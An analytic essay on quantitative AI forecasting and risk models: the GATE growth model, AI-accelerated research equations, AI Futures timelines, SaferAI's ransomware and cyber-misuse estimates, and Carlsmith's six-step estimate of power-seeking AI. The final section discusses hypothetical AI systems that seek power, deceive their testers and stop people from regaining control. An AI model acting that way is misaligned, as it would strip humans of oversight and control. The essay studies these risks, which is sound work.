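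In this formula, neglected tasks become bottlenecks. Suppose machines do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity. If the people who did those tasks stop working, W rises only 2.9-fold, because the other half of the tasks limits it. If they all move to the remaining tasks, W rises 5.8-fold. The planner then has more output to invest, and the loop repeats.

The equations are no less reasonable than those in DICE, but the crucial inputs are weaker. The estimate that full automation requires 10^36.5 calculations comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and the plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of a hundred million. Epoch AI also chose a straight line to relate training compute to automation because it was simple. Carbon dioxide has a similar pattern, since each doubling adds about the same forcing, but physicists can derive that from how the gas absorbs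 infrared.

### GATE's results and the real economy

GATE's default results were already far from reality when the model launched. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) reports that the model's planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, and calls this unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the figure for 2025 at $25 trillion, more than a hundred times the 2024 spending the model starts from. Companies raised their spending steeply in 2025 and 2026, but only to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3 percent. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, consider that extremely unlikely.

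Three additions were meant to make the model's predictions less extreme. With these additions, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure whether full automation is possible, and workers cannot change tasks. The first two together reduced initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. With all three, the simulated economy still grew by 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

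Epoch AI states in GATE's documentation that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and that the quantities are unreliable. GATE also calculates a planner's best choice, which is different from what companies will do. DICE's best carbon price isn't a forecast either, but Barrage and Nordhaus can compare it with a run under current policy, while GATE's default run has no such baseline.

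Potlogea and Ho treat the investment gap as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI. However, investors could see the same opportunity and have a strong incentive to take it. GATE more likely leaves out something investors know about, such as the cost of the robots needed for physical work. Potlogea and Ho accept that the model could be wrong in this way and say they cannot identify the main cause of the gap.

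Sceptics object that GATE ignores robotics, market power and the slow spread of new technology. Some AI researchers, by contrast, find it far too cautious, because in the model technology outside AI never improves and software cannot advance much faster than the wider economy. One outside reviewer praised GATE for separating chips from software and recommended publication, but doubted that a single fixed number could describe how people and machines work together, since an AI system that assists experienced staff today may replace them later.

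The same reviewer pointed out that AI research has useful side effects but also harmful ones, including dangers from weapons and biological hazards, and that developers do not bear all of the harm. GATE includes none of these harms. It has no catastrophe module, and nothing an AI system does in the model can reduce output or kill anyone. GATE is like DICE without the damage function, in which cutting emissions would never be optimal. GATE's result that more investment is optimal therefore does not show that the benefits of faster progress outweigh the risks.

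### When AI research speeds itself up

The most consequential feedback in AI is inside the research itself. Let A now stand for the capability of AI software and R for the research effort that improves it. A standard equation from growth economics, which GATE also uses, is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β),

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.4, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 32 percent, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the easy ones run out.

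Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Every improvement speeds up the next if λ/β is greater than 1, but progress slows down if it is below 1, even though the researchers keep getting better. The table keeps β at 0.32, GATE's default for software.

| λ/β | Time for each doubling of A |
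|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6% longer than the one before |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.25 | 5% shorter |
| 2 | 20% shorter |

If the first doubling takes a year and the ratio is 1.25, the eleventh doubling takes about seven months, and the formula reaches infinity after 18.5 years. With a ratio of 2, it reaches infinity after five years. Real software must have some limit, but nobody knows what it is. GATE's default limit is a 10,000-fold gain over 2025, with a range from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

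The climate feedback formula has a similar threshold at f = 1, but several lines of evidence put f at around 0.6. For AI software, plausible values of λ/β lie on both sides of the threshold.

GATE's figure of 1.25 comes from studies of fields such as computer vision and computer chess. The value of λ comes mainly from the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. For chips, the ratio is about 5.2, based on graphics processors made between 2006 and 2022. But making better chips also takes factories and time. People did most of the research in all these cases, and there is no past case of fully automated research to test the equation against.

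A small change in the assumptions can also remove the acceleration. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and better software does not create more chips. If R therefore grows only as A^0.8, the condition becomes 0.8 × λ/β > 1, and a ratio of 1.25 is exactly on the threshold. GATE measures research in dollars, which produce progress less efficiently than extra researchers would, so its λ is 0.14 and its ratio for software spending is only 0.44. This low ratio helps explain why GATE cannot produce the runaway software progress that some AI researchers expect.

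Direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came in November 2026. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

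Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A mistake like the faulty Uzbek data in Kotz and colleagues' climate study could therefore go unnoticed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. λ/β determines whether it compounds, and estimating λ/β would take a series of speed measurements, because even a perfect measurement of today's speed would not be enough.

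Researchers also disagree about how much faster people have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around 8, and interprets a statement by Anthropic as implying about 40. With λ at 0.4, the equation above gives 5.7. A company whose staff work five times as fast could therefore be close to a feedback loop or far from one.

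### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its current forecasting model begins with the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then simulates how automated coding, and later AI's skill at choosing experiments, speeds up further research. The next milestones are the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which could replace all the human researchers, and then AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The forecasters run the model as a Monte Carlo simulation.

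The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Critics disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially, which greatly affects the estimated date, and nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut the assumed horizon requirement from three years to one because a new model was so impressive.

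In August, Lifland and colleagues responded to these weaknesses by adding methods that use AI companies' revenue and coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months, so the target would be reached in 21 months, in May 2028. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. The date moves to spring 2030 if present uplift is 1.04, and to May 2027 if it is 4 and the doubling time is 3.5 months, the figure Lifland and colleagues derived from the staff surveys.

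Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for each method. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. One reader complained that Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts had not converged even as the predicted dates approached. Lifland replied that the reader's comparison of ratios exaggerated the practical difference, but agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning.

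Their dates have moved in both directions:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025, *AI 2027* | Full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
| About the end of 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

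The forecasters have checked their earlier work more openly than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed its shift to earlier dates mainly to faster progress in coding.

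The November change followed METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4 percent chance even in their most aggressive forecast. Either something unlikely had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be making progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which would have been much less surprising.

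To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a match with an estimated 1.2 for May 2026, because the acceleration then looked less steep. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering works well when the model has the right equations and only its inputs are uncertain. If an equation is wrong, the remaining simulations may match the present for the wrong reason and become inaccurate soon afterwards. Lifland and colleagues found no firm explanation for the error.

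### What a six-week delay would do

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for the company's next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the next day that the AI Futures model's median estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities was only 2 to 3 days.

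The estimate is so small because, in the model, better algorithms and experiments keep accumulating during the six weeks, and the delayed run can use them when it starts. Lifland compares this with a *waiting period* between developing a model and using it for AI research. A 14-day wait for every new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

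This is a good use for such a model because it compares two courses of action and does not require knowing the exact date of superintelligence. An error that shifts both dates by a year would largely cancel out, but the comparison still depends on how much a newly pretrained model speeds up research, which is one of the things researchers understand least. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The small number suits his argument for pausing AI research, but others can test the model using the interactive version the project has put online.

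### How far forecasters still disagree

Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast of AI systems that are more skilled than the most capable people and run in millions of copies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI could design and train its own successors within two years.

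The Epoch AI researcher who tested Claude Code was more cautious in February, estimating that AI would have a 50% chance of completing each of three work tasks on the first try by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. The researcher expected to keep the job for some years after that. Even with conservative settings, GATE's runs have enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades.

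Economists disagree even more widely about how much AI will increase output. Daron Acemoglu expects it to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30 percent in a single year. Potlogea and Ho, who describe both views, argue that confidence in either extreme is unjustified.

Some of this disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. A company could automate its own research in 2027 while hospitals, courts and building sites change slowly, so a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive early and economic growth could still be modest for a while. But the AI Futures forecasters and the more cautious researchers also disagree about AI research itself. By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether the acceleration that METR measured has compounded.

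## Models of harm from the misuse of AI

The models in the previous section forecast what AI will be able to do. Models of misuse assume a given level of AI capability and estimate how much more harm attackers would do with it. Their method comes from nuclear engineering, where analysts had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened.

### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with one event and traces what could follow. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years on average, emergency cooling fails in 1 in 100 of those cases, and the containment building then leaks in 1 in 10 of those failures. The chance of a radioactive release is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million per year.

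A *fault tree* starts with a failure and traces it back to its causes. Emergency cooling might fail if the pump breaks or the power goes out, and the power might go out only if the grid and the backup generator both fail. Analysts multiply probabilities for "and". For "or", they use

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

If the grid fails in 5 percent of emergencies and the generator in 10 percent, both fail in 0.5 percent. If the pump also breaks in 0.5 percent, cooling fails in about 1 percent of emergencies, which is the 1 in 100 in the event tree.

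These formulas assume that the failures are unrelated. If the flood that cuts grid power always disables the generator too, cooling fails in about 5.5 percent of emergencies instead of 1 percent. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut grid power and the tsunami flooded the backup generators.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic use of such methods on nuclear reactors. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, explains why regulators needed the study. They had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, until experts recognised in 1966 that a meltdown could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that meltdowns were very unlikely, which required estimating probabilities. One adviser questioned whether they should dare to undertake such a study before they really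 knew how.

The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of the study in 1979. That March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. About 70 American reactors were running, so the study's figure implied about one meltdown every 290 years. An accident within four years of the study suggests that the figure was too low, though a single accident is weak evidence.

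The study was more successful at identifying causes. It found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events, not from the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island developed from such events. SaferAI hopes that models of AI misuse can also help identify the causes of risk before their numbers are reliable. However, reactor analysts could draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they did not have to account for attackers, who change their behaviour when defences improve.

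### From attempts to annual damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's method in six steps. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each one into parameters, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmarks, ask experts how each score would change the parameters, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. For a deliberate attack, the central equation is

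annual damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $400 million a year.

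That assumes nobody else reacts. If the higher profits attract another 20 groups, the damage reaches $800 million. If victims instead improve their defences until only 1 percent of attempts succeed, the damage falls back to $100 million.

The equation also shows which input most needs further research. The table varies each input over an invented range, one at a time, starting from the $100 million case.

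| Input | Plausible range | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 15–25 | $75–125 million |
| Attempts per group | 3–8 | $60–160 million |
| Chance of success | 0.5–8% | $25–400 million |
| Damage per success | $30–80 million | $60–160 million |

The chance of success is the input most worth studying next. If a developer had decided to withhold any model that would raise annual damage above $300 million, the chance of success would also be the only input that could change the decision by itself. A precise count of criminal groups would be easier to defend, but it would be of almost no use.

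### A model of ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur altering invoices to a government stealing missile designs. It gives the most detail on an attack in which a gang of about ten people steals a small or medium-sized firm's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

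| Input, without AI | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Chance of then running hostile software | 50% | 20–90% |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $165,000 | $50,000–400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000–1.5 million |

An attack has nine steps that could fail, including the two in the table. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the steps can depend on each other. Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4 percent chance of success. At that rate, ten gangs making 200 attempts each would succeed 128 times a year and do about $104 million of damage.

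The evidence behind these numbers is thin, because criminals don't publicly report their failed attempts. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. They got 150 from the gang's working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the number of ransoms a gang might need to stay motivated, and they settled on 200. The figure of 350 assumed that 10 percent of attempts succeed. With their own success rate of 6.4 percent, it would have been nearly 550, which is above the top of their range.

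A rough check suggests the baseline may be too high. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates, the groups or individuals who carried out its attacks. It hit more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about 3 per affiliate per year. The gangs in the model each succeed about 13 times. The two figures are compatible if most of LockBit's affiliates were individuals, but Murray and colleagues define an affiliate elsewhere in the model as a whole gang.

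This matters less for uplift than for total damage. If the baseline is four times too high and AI doubles the damage, the model still gives the right ratio. A government deciding how much to spend on defence would need the dollar figure as well.

### How experts turned scores into uplift

Murray and colleagues reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two for their indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with help from an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

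Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again. One scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

Experts gave fairly similar estimates of probabilities but disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the AI systems in the questions became more capable. This may be partly because the number of attackers, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

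The benchmark scores were also a problem because AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks, although the system had solved only two of those. They needed a rule like this to place a real system on the experts' scale, but the experts' answers were about a system with different strengths.

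Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time preserves some of the links between inputs, since an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect them to be more successful. The model otherwise treats the main inputs as independent.

### Language models as substitute experts

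Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one. For the others, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times the language model's estimate. The language model also sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, which makes no sense if the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

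With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, in which the attacker uses a deceptive email to get into a victim's inbox. Estimated damage rose further with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI, and no single input explained most of the increase. The range of possible damage widened in almost every scenario as AI improved.

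Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long upper tail, and the language model tended to replace them with narrow, symmetric ones.

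For example, the simulation calculates the mean of a quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the most likely number of gangs is 10, with limits of 1 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the limits to 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10. That is a 26 percent drop, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer gangs. If all four inputs in the equation fell by 26 percent, estimated damage would fall by 70 percent.

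The direction of the results is therefore more credible for phishing than for espionage, but the exact multiples are not credible for either. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the numbers. The ransomware model is the strongest of the nine because human experts estimated its uplift, but nobody has tested it against real incidents.

### Asking about the total directly

A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers described the AI system to them and asked for the total annual damage. The experts could then allow for things the model leaves out, such as more attackers taking up a profitable crime or companies spending more on defence. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. It conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose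 any accuracy gained, and plans to use both methods and compare them.

The commenter has the better argument about total damage, because the total in the invented example above varied eightfold depending on how people reacted. The detailed model is more useful for deciding what to defend, because it shows which obstacles matter most to attackers, and a single estimate of total damage does not. In the ransomware model, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for gangs without AI, but moving between machines was the bigger obstacle for gangs with the AI of late 2025.

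Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used both approaches. They modelled worms that spread by themselves and destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, and identified one rare skill as the main obstacle to making them. They also surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. The group's median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if AI made that skill widely available. Expected annual damage was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars.

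This conditional projection gives AI developers one specific skill to test for. It also covers rare, very large losses, which the SaferAI models handle poorly. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean two $50 million attacks every year or a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such extremes and recommend modelling them separately.

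### When rough bands are more honest

The largest blackout in SaferAI's nine scenarios cuts power to about a million customers. A report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic attack on the American grid that would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That would be 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Past attacks provide little evidence about whether the probability of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

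For such cases, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a different method in 2025. As Murray and colleagues describe it, analysts place each scenario in one of ten levels of risk, based on bands of severity and likelihood that span orders of magnitude. They calculate the likelihood as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose analysts can only narrow the first probability to between 10 and 100 percent, the second to between 0.1 and 1 percent, and the third to between 1 and 10 percent. Their product is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 30,000, but reporting only that number would hide nearly all of the uncertainty.

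The UK's National Risk Register already plots dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

Bands represent uncertainty more honestly than point estimates when informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more and no data could settle the matter soon. They are a poor choice for ordinary ransomware, where the important changes may be much smaller. If a band runs from 1 to 10 percent, a safeguard that cuts the risk from 8 to 2 percent may seem to achieve nothing, while a change from 11 to 9 percent moves the risk into a lower band. A point estimate with a stated range avoids both problems, provided that readers don't quote the estimate without the range. Bands also don't account for scenarios or reactions that the analysts failed to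 consider.

### Checking a model against a year of attacks

Suppose AI helps people find so many software flaws that the number recorded doubles in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent.

The number of exploited flaws would have doubled, from 700 to 1,400, even though the share held steady. A useful model would predict which of three things will happen. If attackers only have time to exploit a fixed number of flaws, the share should halve to 0.7 percent. If the number they exploit grows as fast as the number recorded, the share should stay the same, as it does in these invented figures. If AI helps attackers exploit flaws more than it helps anyone find them, the share should rise.

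Even real figures of this kind would not test SaferAI's estimates, because the number of known flaws is not an input to the equation. The ransomware model assumes that there are already more vulnerable firms than gangs have time to attack. A longer list of flaws should therefore change little by itself, and most of the extra damage should come from AI saving the gangs work or making their attacks more successful. Doubling the number of exploited flaws also need not double the damage, because one flaw might let criminals into ten thousand firms and another into none.

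Testing the model properly would require predicting, before the next year begins, the number of attempted attacks, the share that succeed and the resulting losses, with a range for each. The model would also need a forecast of how defenders will use AI. When a software company finds and repairs a flaw, customers who install the repair are safer, but criminals who learn of the flaw can attack customers who have not yet installed it. SaferAI's models hold defences constant, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

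Predictions are hard to check without reliable figures for past damage. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) found that plausible estimates had differed by several orders of magnitude. It narrowed the range to provide a baseline. If estimates of last year's losses differ by a factor of ten, a doubling this year could go unnoticed. Better accounting of losses may therefore improve these models more than another round of expert estimates would.

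*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to show when risk is approaching an agreed limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. SaferAI's models are already Bayesian networks, but updating them will help only if someone records the attempted attacks and losses that the models are meant to predict.

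### Why biological attacks are harder to calibrate

Cybercrime happens often enough to count, but biological attacks are so rare that, for recent years, Murray and colleagues can use the record only to set an upper limit on the risk. If a certain kind of attack had a yearly probability of 10 percent, the chance of 30 years without one would be only about 4 percent. Such a gap would, however, easily fit a yearly probability of 1 percent or 1 in 10,000.

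New evidence would also arrive too slowly. If AI tripled the yearly probability of an attack from 1 to 3 percent, there would still be a 74 percent chance of none in the next ten years. A model that correctly predicted the tripling would probably look wrong for a decade, whereas a tripling of ransomware attacks should be obvious within a year.

Researchers can test some parts of these models with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmless task with and without AI. The results provide little evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they would persist after failing, or how well skill at the harmless task carries over to a real attempt. The damage from an epidemic is also harder to estimate than the damage from ransomware, because an outbreak could end after a few cases or spread around the world.

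Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that calculates how much hypothetical results of such studies would each raise the probability of an epidemic. Researchers can then agree on what a result would mean before anyone knows it, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. The calculation still depends on a baseline probability, for which history provides little evidence. SaferAI is now extending its method to biological and other weapons, where the evidence would usually support nothing more precise than an order-of-magnitude range.

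## Estimates of the risk of losing control of AI

Models of misuse can draw on some record of past attacks, but there is no such record for a catastrophic loss of control. Some researchers therefore estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to one, much as reactor analysts do with an event tree. Others ask experts and skilled forecasters for an overall probability. Tests of AI systems and records of real incidents could eventually replace some of the guesswork.

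### A six-step argument

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would achieve. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, a system with faulty goals might try to gain power and stop people from taking it back, because power helps with almost any goal.

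| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
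| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth steps reduce the total most. Carlsmith doubted the third because ordinary testing should reveal many faults before release, and because a system would deceive its testers only if it had a particular pattern of incentives. He doubted the fifth because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of humanity, and people would have strong reasons to respond before the harm reached that scale.

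In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the probabilities of the six steps can raise it further. Setting them to 80, 90, 60, 80, 60 and 95 percent gives a product of about 20 percent, although none is more than 20 percentage points above its original value. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

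AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so many people would now give the first step a much higher probability. But raising that probability to 100 percent would increase the original product only to 7.9 percent, so most of the disagreement must be about whether developers can control such systems and whether people would correct failures in time.

### Where the multiplication can go wrong

The product is right only if each probability takes full account of the steps before it, which is hard to do by intuition. Suppose controlling an AI system's goals is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, steps 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 percent. If it is easy, they have probabilities of 10, 40 and 10 percent. The averages are 40, 65 and 40 percent, the same as the figures in the table.

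Multiplying those averages gives a 10 percent chance that all three steps happen. The true chance in this example is 22 percent, because if step 3 happens, control is probably hard, which makes the next two steps more likely. The correct conditional probabilities for steps 4 and 5 are 84 and 66 percent, and using them raises the final risk from 5 to 11 percent. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities and warned of this problem, but nobody can tell from the answers whether someone avoided it.

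Splitting an argument into more steps can also lower the result artificially. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so they might give each of ten steps a probability of 90 percent, which yields a product of only 35 percent. As a check, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. This check is weak because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep the two versions consistent. A short argument, however, can hide how many things must go wrong, and some events do require many.

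*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the whole framing of the question. The reviewer thinks the question should be how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking how a catastrophe could come about biases the estimate downwards. For example, the risk is 26 percent if catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80 percent, but 74 percent if survival requires six things to go right, each with the same probability.

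Neither version is correct for every kind of danger. The second makes sense if many developers are building dangerous systems and a single failure anywhere would be fatal. But it leaves out the chance that humanity will survive without meeting every requirement, as it has with earlier dangers.

The six steps also leave out other routes to disaster. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or a less capable system might seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Small omissions can add up. Five more independent routes, each with a probability of 1 percent, would raise a risk of 5.1 percent to 9.8 percent.

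Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how AI could cause several kinds of harm at once, such as disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons, and how each could make the others worse. For instance, a government that has lost its citizens' trust would find it harder to manage an epidemic. This threat doesn't require a power-seeking machine. Bales argues only that it is plausible enough to study, and gives no probability. The scenario resembles the chains of failures that Kemp and colleagues want climate researchers to study, and its probability would be equally hard to calculate.

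### An interactive version and its critics

In 2023, the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned the six steps into an interactive model. Users move a slider for each step and see the resulting risk. They can also load the answers of experts who reviewed the argument at the request of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was about 9 percent, but their answers varied widely, and a few reviewers were reluctant to use the six steps.

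The model can also replace each single probability with a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates added uncertainty to each step and calculated a best estimate of 1.6 percent, arguing that the mean is misleading when the possible values span several orders of magnitude. When the modellers did something similar with Carlsmith's figures, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, which seems counterintuitive because they had only added uncertainty.

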